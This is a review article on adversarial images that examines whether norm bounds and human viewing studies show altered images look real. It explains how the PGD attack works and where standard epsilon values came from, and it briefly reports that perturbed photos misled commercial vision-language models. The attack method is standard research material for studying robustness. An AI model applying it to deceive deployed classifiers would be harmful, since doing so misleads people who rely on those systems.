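# Checking whether adversarial images look real: norm bounds and independent human viewers

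## What it means for an adversarial image to look real

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a computer vision model misreads it, although people should still see what the original showed. In the usual example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a network that names the object in a photograph. For every colour value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it in that direction, using the same tiny amount for all the values. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption for the same pictures in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*.

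The perturbation (the pixel-by-pixel difference between an altered image and its original) had a size of .007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes it as smaller than that step, and so too small for a standard PNG file to store.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work on defences, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used altered photographs to mislead two current commercial models, GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% of the time.

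Anyone with access to the model can confirm that it gets an adversarial image wrong, but it is harder to confirm that the image looks real to people. Researchers either limit the size of the perturbation, measured by a mathematical distance, or show the images to people. What they can conclude from either check depends on what they mean by "looks real", and authors use at least four different meanings.

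### The human inspector

Researchers usually care how an adversarial image looks to people for security reasons. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that if a person recognises an input as an attack, ordinary measures can often prevent the harm. Their example is a traveller in disguise at an airport, whom staff can detain. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) call this person the "inspector", who picks out suspicious items before they reach the classifier. The attacker then has to fool both the inspector and the model with the same image.

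Such an inspector may be rare in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or system whose attacker would need a change that no human could detect, and could not find a compelling one. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past copyright-matching software, but the audience will tolerate a cropped picture. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A less visible change helps attackers, who may go undetected for longer or find it easier to deny the attack, but they don't need it.

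Even when an inspector is on duty, they rarely have to compare two pictures. Gilmer and colleagues describe guards who watch an entrance while a camera system looks for banned faces. The guards check that everyone's face is visible and that nobody behaves oddly, but they do not know the banned people by sight, so they cannot compare a disguised face with the undisguised one. Viewers in Sen and colleagues' experiment could always go back to the original image, but Sen and colleagues concede that a working inspector may not have it.

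There is also a scientific reason to care whether adversarial images look real, and it requires comparing them with the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues found the panda example disappointing because computer vision researchers had been using distance inside a network to approximate perceptual distance, yet the network put two images that look almost identical in different classes. Their argument depends only on people being unable to tell the two images apart, so it holds even if no one is inspecting the images.

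### Four claims under one word

An altered image is *imperceptible* if people cannot tell it from its original when they can compare the two. Gilmer and colleagues prefer "indistinguishable", which stresses the comparison, and they point out that whether viewers notice a difference depends on how long they have to decide and how motivated they are to find one. Calling an image imperceptible is therefore incomplete without describing the viewing conditions.

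An image is *realistic* if people who see it alone take it for an unmodified image as often as they do real ones. The last few words of that definition matter. For *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants looked at one image at a time and answered "Is this image original or modified?". They called the altered images from the least detectable attack original 57.0% of the time. Against the 50% that a coin would produce, that looks like success. But the same people called untouched images original 91.5% of the time, and that is the figure an attack has to match. (With eight viewers the study is a pointer at best, as its authors acknowledge.)

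Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test and report that viewers judged 58% of the altered images to be clean when no colour value had changed by more than 16 steps out of 255. In the same session, viewers judged 98% of the unaltered images to be clean. With a limit of 8 steps, viewers flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones. Knowing that some of the images were altered probably made these viewers more alert, but they were still about four times as likely to flag an altered image as a clean one.

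An image is *label-preserving* if people name the same object in it as in the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) builds a contest around this idea. Several people label each picture as clearly a bird, clearly a bicycle or neither, and the organisers keep the picture only if everyone chooses bird or everyone chooses bicycle. An image can be label-preserving and still look obviously altered, such as a picture of a bicycle with heavy grain or a scribble across the frame.

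The remaining claim is that an image is *unsuspicious in its setting*, meaning that a person who sees it where the attacker uses it would find no reason to step in. Gilmer and colleagues define a "non-suspicious input" as anything that would appear to a human to be real, which nearly equates this claim with realism. But the two claims are different. Anyone can see the stickers on a stop sign, yet few drivers would report them, while an untouched holiday photograph would raise questions in a folder of chest X-rays. Viewers who see images on a blank screen, without being told where they would appear, cannot settle this claim.

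A recoloured wall shows how far the claims can separate. ColorFool, an attack by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, first divides a photograph into regions. It leaves people alone, shifts the colours of sky, water and vegetation only within ranges that look natural, and may give everything else any colour at all while keeping the lightness fixed. Suppose that a beige bedroom wall comes out green. Beside the original, the change is obvious. Alone, the picture gives a viewer little reason for doubt, because bedroom walls come in many colours, and it is plainly still a bedroom. So the image fails as imperceptible and may well succeed as realistic and label-preserving. (It would be highly suspicious to the person who sleeps there.)

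Shamsabadi and colleagues use "unnoticeable" to mean that viewers perceive the objects' shapes and arrangement as in the original and that the colours look natural. This definition combines preserved content with a degree of realism, though most readers would take the word to mean imperceptible. Whether ColorFool's own pictures pass as real is a separate question that only viewers can answer.

A slightly rotated photograph can also look real while differing visibly from the original, even though its colours haven't changed. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, fooled classifiers by rotating images up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their size. The worst such combination for each picture cut a standard model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 76% to 31%. A photograph of a dog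 tilted by five degrees still shows a dog and looks as if someone held the camera carelessly, though the tilt is visible beside the original. Whether the picture looks real also depends on how the empty corners left by rotation are filled. Engstrom and colleagues normally filled them with black, which makes it clear that somebody has edited the file, but they also tried filling them with a reflection of the picture.

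### Measuring the size of a change

A distance replaces the viewer with arithmetic. A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), here on a scale from 0 to 1. Write $x$ for the original, $x'$ for the altered image and $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation. The $L_p$ norms are a family of measures of the size of $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

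Attacks on images mostly use three members of the family, for which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the standard account:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max(|\delta_1|, \dots, |\delta_n|)$$

$L_0$ counts changed values, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length and $L_\infty$ is the largest single change. (Papers differ on $L_0$ for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once rather than three times.) A norm bound is a limit $\varepsilon$ on one of these numbers. In the usual formal definition, which Salvatore and colleagues restate, the altered image must make the network choose a wrong class, and the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_p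 \leq \varepsilon$. The definition uses this inequality in place of a human viewer's judgement, though Salvatore and colleagues say only that it "often" makes the perturbation imperceptible.

To see how loose the connection can be, take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. It has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Move every one of them up or down by 8/255, and the $L_2$ size of the perturbation is

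$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 12.2$$

Now take the same image, find a black square of 7 by 7 pixels and turn it white. That changes $7 \times 7 \times 3 = 147$ values by 1 each, for an $L_2$ size of

$$\sqrt{147} \times 1 \approx 12.1$$

| Change | $L_0$ (values) | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 | A faint texture |
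| 7 by 7 black square turned white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 | A white block |

The two changes are nearly the same size in $L_2$. The texture is about a thousand times larger than the block in $L_0$, while the block is about 32 times larger than the texture in $L_\infty$. $L_\infty$ happens to agree with what people see here, but none of the three norms measures how the changes are arranged in the image. Shuffling the entries of $\delta$ among the pixels leaves all three norms the same, as long as no colour value goes below 0 or above 1. But the arrangement affects what people see. If half the values are raised by 8/255 and the other half are lowered by the same amount, the result may look like fine grain or a faint second picture, depending only on which values are raised.

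### Sufficient and necessary bounds

Sharif and colleagues put the relation between a bound and human judgement as two logical conditions. A bound is *sufficient* if everything inside it looks unchanged:

$$\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; x' \text{ looks unchanged}$$

It is *necessary* if everything that looks unchanged lies inside it:

$$x' \text{ looks unchanged} \;\Rightarrow\; \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$$

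An author who concludes that images look fine because the attack stayed within a bound is relying on sufficiency. An author who concludes that a model is safe from every attack people would miss, because it withstood all perturbations inside the bound, is relying on necessity. Both conditions are general statements, so a single counterexample refutes either one. Sen and colleagues call an image inside the bound that people notice a false acceptance, and one outside it that people miss a false rejection. False acceptances lead an attacker to send out images that the inspector will catch, while false rejections give the defender a misplaced sense of security. Insufficiency can also harm a defender who trains a model to ignore every change inside the bound, because the model may learn to give an image its old label after people have stopped seeing the old object in it.

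If viewers accept the texture as unchanged, no value of $\varepsilon$ makes the $L_2$ bound classify both the texture and the block correctly. A bound loose enough to admit the texture also admits the block, so it is not sufficient. A bound tight enough to exclude the block also excludes the texture, so it is not necessary.

A norm bound is sufficient for an adversarial image to look real if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change they call impossible to detect visually. But such a small bound is not necessary, because it excludes other images that look real. The usual bounds are not necessary either, since they exclude slightly rotated photographs. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32-by-32-pixel pictures after slight rotations and shifts. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed,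 the $L_2$ distance was at least 15.83 and the $L_\infty$ distance was at least 0.87. An $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 on an image of that size allows an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.74.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that images close in norm look alike, but deny that images that look alike must be close in norm. Sharif and colleagues reject both claims. The problem is partly that "looks unchanged" can mean any of the four claims, and the same bound may be sufficient for one but not another. The behavioural experiments also tested different claims. Sharif and colleagues asked people what object they saw, whereas Sen and colleagues asked them to stop at the first change they noticed.

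### A definition that puts people back in

For an unrestricted attack, one that recolours or regenerates parts of an image under no pixel norm bound, there is no inequality to stand in for the viewer. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people, complain of "a lack of precision" in how the field describes them, and offer a definition. It starts from an original $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the model $f$ gets right. Without that requirement, an attacker could claim success for a picture that the model had already misread, or for pushing the model from one acceptable label to another. An image $x'$ made from $x$ by a transformation with no $L_p$ limit on its pixels is then an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

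1. *Semantic preservation.* The label that people most often give $x'$ is the one they most often give $x$: $h(x') = h(x)$, where $h$ stands for the most common label among human annotators.
2. *Attack success.* The model gives $x'$ some other label: $f(x') \neq h(x')$.
3. *Δ-imperceptibility.* People's average rating of how modified the images seem differs by no more than a tolerance Δ between altered and original images: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \leq \Delta$, with $x$ drawn from the source collection $\mathcal{X}$ and $R_H$ the human rating.

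Semantic preservation is a weaker form of the label-preserving claim. It depends only on the viewers' most common answer, so an image could still qualify if four in ten viewers gave a different answer. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have rejected that image.

Despite its name, Δ-imperceptibility is a version of realism. People rate the images one at a time, and one of the informal properties behind Fazlija and colleagues' definition is that a human does not perceive the image "on its own" as modified. An image in which a bedroom wall has been turned green could therefore pass. Images are judged against the source collection, not against a general standard of photographic quality. This makes sense for ImageNet, where many of the unaltered pictures are old, badly lit or low in resolution, so an altered image may look just as poor and still pass.

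Although the definition is worded for a single $x'$, the averages in this condition run over images drawn from $\mathcal{X}$, so a study can only establish whether a batch of images meets it. A batch can have a good average even if a few of its images fail badly. Researchers also have to choose Δ, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 rating points based on their own data. None of the three conditions specifies where the image will appear or who will look at it, so an attack can satisfy them all and still fail to get past the inspector.

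## Setting a norm bound, and why researchers use one

An attack that alters an image in many small steps can push it outside the norm bound, so after each step the attack moves the image back to the nearest point inside the bound. Researchers call this *projection*.

### How an attack stays inside the bound

The single-step method behind the panda picture needs no such correction, because it moves each colour value by exactly $\varepsilon$ and stops. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the step many times with smaller moves, which fools networks more often at moderate bounds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), both to attack networks and to train them to resist attacks. One round of it is

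$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would increase the loss. Taking the sign keeps only that direction. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection.

For an $L_\infty$ bound, projection means clipping. The attack treats every colour value separately and stops it at $\varepsilon$ above or below the original:

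$$\Pi_\infty(z)_i = \min\big(x_i + \varepsilon,\ \max(x_i - \varepsilon,\ z_i)\big)$$

If a pixel value starts at 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a bound of 8 and a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, above the bound's limit, so clipping returns it to 128. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with this bound and step size, using seven attack steps, three more than needed to reach the limit.

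For an $L_2$ bound, projection means rescaling. If the perturbation as a whole is too long, the attack shrinks every entry by the same factor:

$$\Pi_2(x + \delta) = x + \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

The faint texture and the white block from the earlier example both have an $L_2$ size of about 12, so an $L_2$ bound of 3 shrinks their pixel changes to about a quarter. The texture's changes drop from 8/255 to about 2/255, and the white block turns dark grey, at about 63/255. An $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 would leave the texture as it is and darken the block to 8/255, which is nearly black. Under either bound, the attack finally clips the image to the valid range from 0 to 1, which cannot enlarge the perturbation because the original image was already in that range.

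The attack doesn't take into account how the picture looks. It increases the loss as far as the bound permits, and it usually makes the largest change allowed. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the largest change was exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset. Attacks can also distribute the same amount of change differently across the image. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) compares attacks that may change colour values by 4 steps out of 255 on average. Earlier attacks put about 11% of the total change into the tenth of the image that mattered most by the paper's importance score, while a new attack put 19% to 30% there. On one ImageNet model, the new attack succeeded 42.9% of the time and the best of the others 27.0%. Two attacks with the same bound may therefore produce images that look quite different to a viewer.

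### What a bound makes possible

Researchers check a norm bound by subtracting the original image from the altered one and comparing the size of the difference with the bound. The check takes very little computation, and everyone who repeats it on the same two files gets the same answer.

A bound also lets researchers label altered images without human help. Each altered image used to train a network needs a correct label, and PGD training generates new images throughout. Goodfellow and colleagues described their version of adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points". Gilmer and colleagues call this "label propagation", where an image close enough to a labelled one gets the same label. They add that this works only in a small fraction of the space of possible images, and that evaluating a model automatically is hard anywhere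 else.

Stating a bound makes a robustness claim refutable. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that if a defence is proposed without stating what the attacker may do, it is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the designers claim that their defence resists $L_2$ perturbations up to 1.5, a successful attack of size 1.4 refutes the claim. A successful attack under another norm may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim, which covers only $L_2$ perturbations.

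Fixing the bound leaves fewer possible causes for a difference in results. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, classified 87.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Under an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network and the bound stayed the same, so the decline reflects the strength of the attacks. A fixed bound also lets researchers compare defences from different years. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards with fixed bounds and a standard set of attacks. The best of ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* (2026) reached 70.69% at the same 8/255 bound. The standard attacks usually find more failures than the original papers reported, so the rise from 45.8% probably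 understates the progress.

Researchers can also use a norm bound to spot impossible results. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel value is more than 0.5 from middle grey, so an attacker with a bound above 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle. No classifier could score 70% on identical images, so the attack in that evaluation must have been too weak.

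Finally, a formal certificate of robustness needs an exactly defined set of perturbations. A failed attack proves little, because a better one might succeed, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation of a given image within the bound changes the model's answer. Nobody can write such a proof about "all images that look the same to a person" without first defining that phrase mathematically. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that each proof covers only specific images and that the best defences without proofs often appear to be orders of magnitude more robust.

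A norm bound defines exactly which images count, but finding the worst image inside it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. Published robustness figures therefore come from attacks that may have missed a worse image. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their designers had reported.

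### Where the usual values came from

Goodfellow and colleagues first argued for an $L_\infty$ bound from the precision of cameras and image files. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. They did not appeal to human eyesight, and their argument supports only tiny bounds, such as the .007 used for the panda picture.

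On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the same paper used a bound of 0.25, about 64 times the precision limit. In a footnote, it justifies this bound differently, arguing that the pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and that "human observers can read such images without difficulty". The changes are visible as grey speckle, so the claim is only that they preserve the digit's label.

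Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and later papers adopted both values. They say they chose the set of allowed perturbations so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images", and they cite earlier work for the $L_\infty$ norm, but they offer no evidence from viewers for either number. They write that better notions of perceptual similarity are an important direction for future research. Their 0.3 is also larger than Goodfellow and colleagues' footnote would justify, since it lets a pixel vary over a range of width 0.6. A year later, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that perturbations in recent work, including Mądry and colleagues' paper, were usually large enough to be perceptible.

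The bound of 16/255 on ImageNet goes back to Kurakin and colleagues, who attacked the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 validation images with bounds from 2/255 to 128/255. At the high end, the single-step attack made images unrecognisable even to people. The researchers limited their further experiments to 16/255 or less because people perceive such changes only "as a small noise (if perceived at all)", and because the attacks still caused many errors at that size. By this description, some viewers may notice the noise, but the paper reports no test with viewers to show how many would. Choosing a bound partly because attacks succeed within it is convenient for experiments, but it is a weak basis for calling the images imperceptible.

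RobustBench uses a bound of 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from the literature, where, they write, researchers choose them so that "the true label should stay the same" for every image inside the bound. This is again a claim that the label doesn't change, which is more modest than the claim in many papers' introductions that the perturbation is "imperceptible".

None of these values is based on an experiment with viewers. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms, each with more than 100 citations. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, 50% used norms because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification. The 27 papers are not a random sample, so the percentages describe only widely cited work from 2019 or earlier, which other researchers were most likely to copy.

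### What researchers use now

The conventional bounds have barely changed. RobustBench set bounds of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $L_\infty$ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much accuracy robust models lose on ordinary pictures, uses the same three. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) reports results at both 4/255 and 8/255, so readers can see whether its conclusions depend on the choice of bound.

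Some recent papers still choose a bound because earlier work used it. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its datasets as "similar to all previous works". *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies transfer attacks, in which an attacker builds images on one model and uses them against another. It takes its bounds of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet from "common transfer-attack practice". In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested their theory of how to detect altered images at bounds from 2/255 to 8/255. Their detector rounds pixel values in a way that absorbs very small changes, up to about 0.0018 at one typical setting. They also appeal to convention when they argue that most attacks will exceed this, because budgets in vision research start at 1/255.

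Researchers commonly give transfer attacks on ImageNet a norm bound four times as large as the one the main defence benchmark uses for the same images. Attackers who know an undefended model need far smaller changes than either bound allows. Kurakin and colleagues' single-step attack halved Inception v3's accuracy even at the smallest bounds they tried. Transfer attacks are harder, which may explain why researchers settled on a looser bound for them, but viewers can notice changes just as well when an image was made using a different model. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) labels 8/255 "medium" and 16/255 "high".

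*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a norm bound of 4/255 for its main results on transfer because larger bounds can exaggerate an attack's success by allowing more distortion. At 16/255, one attack succeeded 100% of the time against every tested defence that cleans images before classifying them. When every attempt succeeds, the experiment can't distinguish a well-designed attack from one that relies on heavy distortion.

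A few researchers adjust the bound to suit the images. *SORA* lowers it to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a greyscale dataset, to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true label. The usual bound for MNIST's greyscale digits is about 25 times as large. People can still read high-contrast digits under far more noise than they can most greyscale images, so a value of $\varepsilon$ means little unless the dataset is known. The reduction to 3/255 rests on the researchers' own judgement, though they print sample images for readers to inspect.

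### The bound as a test problem

Carlini and colleagues offer the best defence of norm bounds, and it does not depend on a bound describing human sight well. They call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. But they argue that the problem is well defined, and that a model which cannot resist small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers, though a model which can resist them may fail too. Croce and colleagues agree, calling robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations necessary but not sufficient. On this view, failing a norm-bounded test is more informative than passing it.

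The defence of norm bounds also applies to research that doesn't involve a human inspector. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons besides security for studying adversarial images: to find a system's worst-case behaviour, and to measure how far machines remain from human abilities. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it. For such a search, it makes little difference whether a person would notice the change, as long as the correct answer stays the same.

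That proviso brings people back in. Let $B$ be the set of images inside the bound and $R$ the set that a realistic attacker could use. A failure in $B$ is also a failure in $R$ only if

$$B \subseteq R$$

The test-problem defence holds only if people still see the original object in every image in $B$, because a model that changes its answer when the object has really changed has made no mistake. The bound must therefore guarantee that every image within it keeps its original label, even if the change is visible. This is plausible for a bound of 8/255 on ordinary photographs, but less plausible for 0.3 on MNIST.

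The realistic attacker must also be able to produce the images in $B$, and someone in a disguise may not be able to, because they can't control individual pixels. Some experimental evidence supports the defence here. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered images and photographed them with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. But "almost certainly" is still an unproven judgement about typical attackers.

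### The case against the test problem

Gilmer and colleagues object that studying norm-bounded perturbations has not taught researchers what they hoped to learn. They say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant these perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best solutions train a model directly against the bound and do not seem to resist other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues' account carries weight because Goodfellow co-wrote their paper, and he also co-wrote Carlini and colleagues' defence of the same problem.

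To demonstrate this, they took Mądry and colleagues' MNIST defence, which nobody had yet broken within its bound of 0.3, and changed only the background of each digit. They did not alter any pixel brighter than 0.7, or any pixel within two pixels of one that bright. The digits stayed legible, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of how the model worked. Both attacks go far outside the bound, so they don't contradict anything Mądry and colleagues claimed. But they show that a defence which holds within its bound can still be of little use to someone who needs a digit reader that cannot be fooled.

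Training against a bound can also make a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.8% of them after ordinary training and 12.7% after training against PGD. *VanillaBench* reports that recent robust models are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary models of the same design. These added errors make it easier to carry out what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong.

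Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, goes further and blames the bound for steering researchers towards the wrong models. A self-driving car should read a defaced sign correctly whether or not the defacement is visible, and nobody can station a person beside every automated system to check its inputs. Borji would count as adversarial any $x'$ for which

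$$g(x') = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq g(x)$$

where $f$ is the model and $g$ gives the true label, according to human experts or physical measurement. This includes rotation, blur and heavy noise, and Borji wants to measure a model's accuracy over the whole range of change rather than only in the region that people cannot see.

This is a better goal than robustness inside a small bound, but it is much harder to measure. Researchers running an attack have to check its constraint at every step, and no panel of experts can supply $g(x')$ millions of times. Borji's piece is an opinion essay and includes no experiment showing that dropping the bound would lead to better models. Gilmer and colleagues offer practical advice that is easier to follow. They say that researchers who claim a security benefit should start from a real system and what its attackers can do, and that those who keep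 the norm bound should give some other reason for it. Carlini and colleagues similarly tell researchers in their checklist to "think carefully and justify any $\ell_p$ bounds".

### Uses that survive

A norm bound is useful even if it models human sight poorly. A certificate remains true because it is a theorem about a set of images, not about viewers. Rankings of defences also still hold as comparisons of resistance to one kind of change. Croce and colleagues also list uses of norm-bounded robustness outside security, including transfer learning, where a model trained on one task helps with another, and making a network's decisions easier to interpret. Those benefits depend on whether the training works, not on human perception.

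A model's error inside the bound still counts as a failure as long as people would give the altered picture its original label. This condition is much easier to meet than imperceptibility. At equal $\varepsilon$, a researcher can say which attack fools a model more often, but not which one is harder to see.

Keeping a perturbation within 8/255 does not establish that people will not notice it. A defender also cannot conclude from a norm bound that a model is safe from every attack that people would miss. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* shows how to report a bound without assuming that the perturbation is invisible. It gives the bound, the largest change actually made, and two computed measures of visual similarity, by which the perturbation is comparable to a minor crop and resize. It acknowledges that a minority of the changes are perceptible on close inspection,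 and describes the perturbation as small and "budget-bounded", with "no claim of invisibility".

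## Testing a bound against the labels people give

Researchers ask one group of people what the original images show and another group what the altered images show, to check whether people still give the altered images their original labels. If the groups disagree about an image, the perturbation has changed its content while staying inside the bound.

The groups are separate because someone who has just seen a clean 3 will probably read a smudged copy of it as a 3 too. Sharif and colleagues preferred this indirect method to asking people how similar two images are, because images can be similar in many ways (both may contain the colour blue). They reason that two images are definitely dissimilar if the groups disagree, but only likely to be similar if the groups agree.

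The label test is easy to pass. People who cannot tell an altered image from its original will give both the same label, so a changed label proves that the change was perceptible. An unchanged label does not prove that the change was imperceptible, because people can notice a change and still give the same label. Labels also don't measure realism, because a 3 that somebody has neatly turned into an 8 may look like an ordinary 8.

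### An early check with handwritten digits

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, ran an early version of this test on MNIST digits. Their attack turns selected pixels up to full brightness until the network classifies the digit as a different one chosen by the attacker. It succeeded 97% of the time, and the successful images differed from the originals in an average of 4.02% of pixels, or about 32 of 784.

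The researchers then recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them which digit, if any, each sample showed. People correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. In a further experiment, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals if the attack changed each pixel's brightness by no more than 70% of the full range. $L_0$ doesn't measure the size of these changes, because it only counts how many pixels changed. The three groups of participants add up to 461, so some people may have taken part in more than one experiment.

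Papernot and colleagues conclude that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they tested only whether people could still read the digits. When the attack changes 14.29% of the pixels, it sets 112 of them to full brightness, and anyone would see the speckle. The evidence about labels is also weaker than it sounds, because people's error rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10%. Every altered image came from a single attack that was not designed to mislead people, and a bound also allows images that this attack would never make.

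### Two kinds of image at the same distance

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that supplies participants for online studies, and ran a separate study for each of the three norms. Each participant saw only originals, only images from an ordinary attack, or only images made to mislead people as well as the network. Each labelled 25 pictures by choosing from ten categories and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The attacks targeted Mądry and colleagues' robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which were among the hardest to fool at the time.

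The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Originals | Ordinary attack | Misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, MNIST | 4.9% of pixels (ordinary), 4.5% (misleading) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The $L_0$ study used Papernot and colleagues' attack as the ordinary attack. A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible and checking the network's classification along the way. People were almost as confident about these digits (4.19 out of 5) as about the others, but a majority vote got none of them right because the edits had turned them into other digits.

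For the colour pictures, a program made both kinds of image with much the same attack and at the same distance, but with different scores on SSIM, a computed measure of how similar two images look. In the $L_2$ study, the attack began from an altered picture with either a high or a low SSIM to the original, always at a distance of 6. In the $L_\infty$ study, the program raised or lowered SSIM after every step. People's confidence averaged about 3 for the misleading colour pictures, compared with more than 4 for the originals. Many of the misleading pictures had probably become hard to recognise without clearly turning into something else.

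A bound is sufficient only if every image inside it looks unchanged, so these images show that the bounds were not sufficient at the sizes tested. The clearest case is $L_0$, where the misleading digits were on average slightly closer to their originals than the ordinary adversarial images were. A limit on changed pixels that allows the typical ordinary image therefore also allows the typical misleading one. At an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1, even the ordinary attack lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, although the program had been raising SSIM throughout.

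Sharif and colleagues claim only that the bounds in earlier papers would permit images that people misread, not that the changes to the images in those papers were perceptible. Their own images were 28 or 32 pixels across, which they showed at up to four times that size. They measured only the labels people gave, and they acknowledge that finding out whether an image would make an airport guard suspicious would take a different test.

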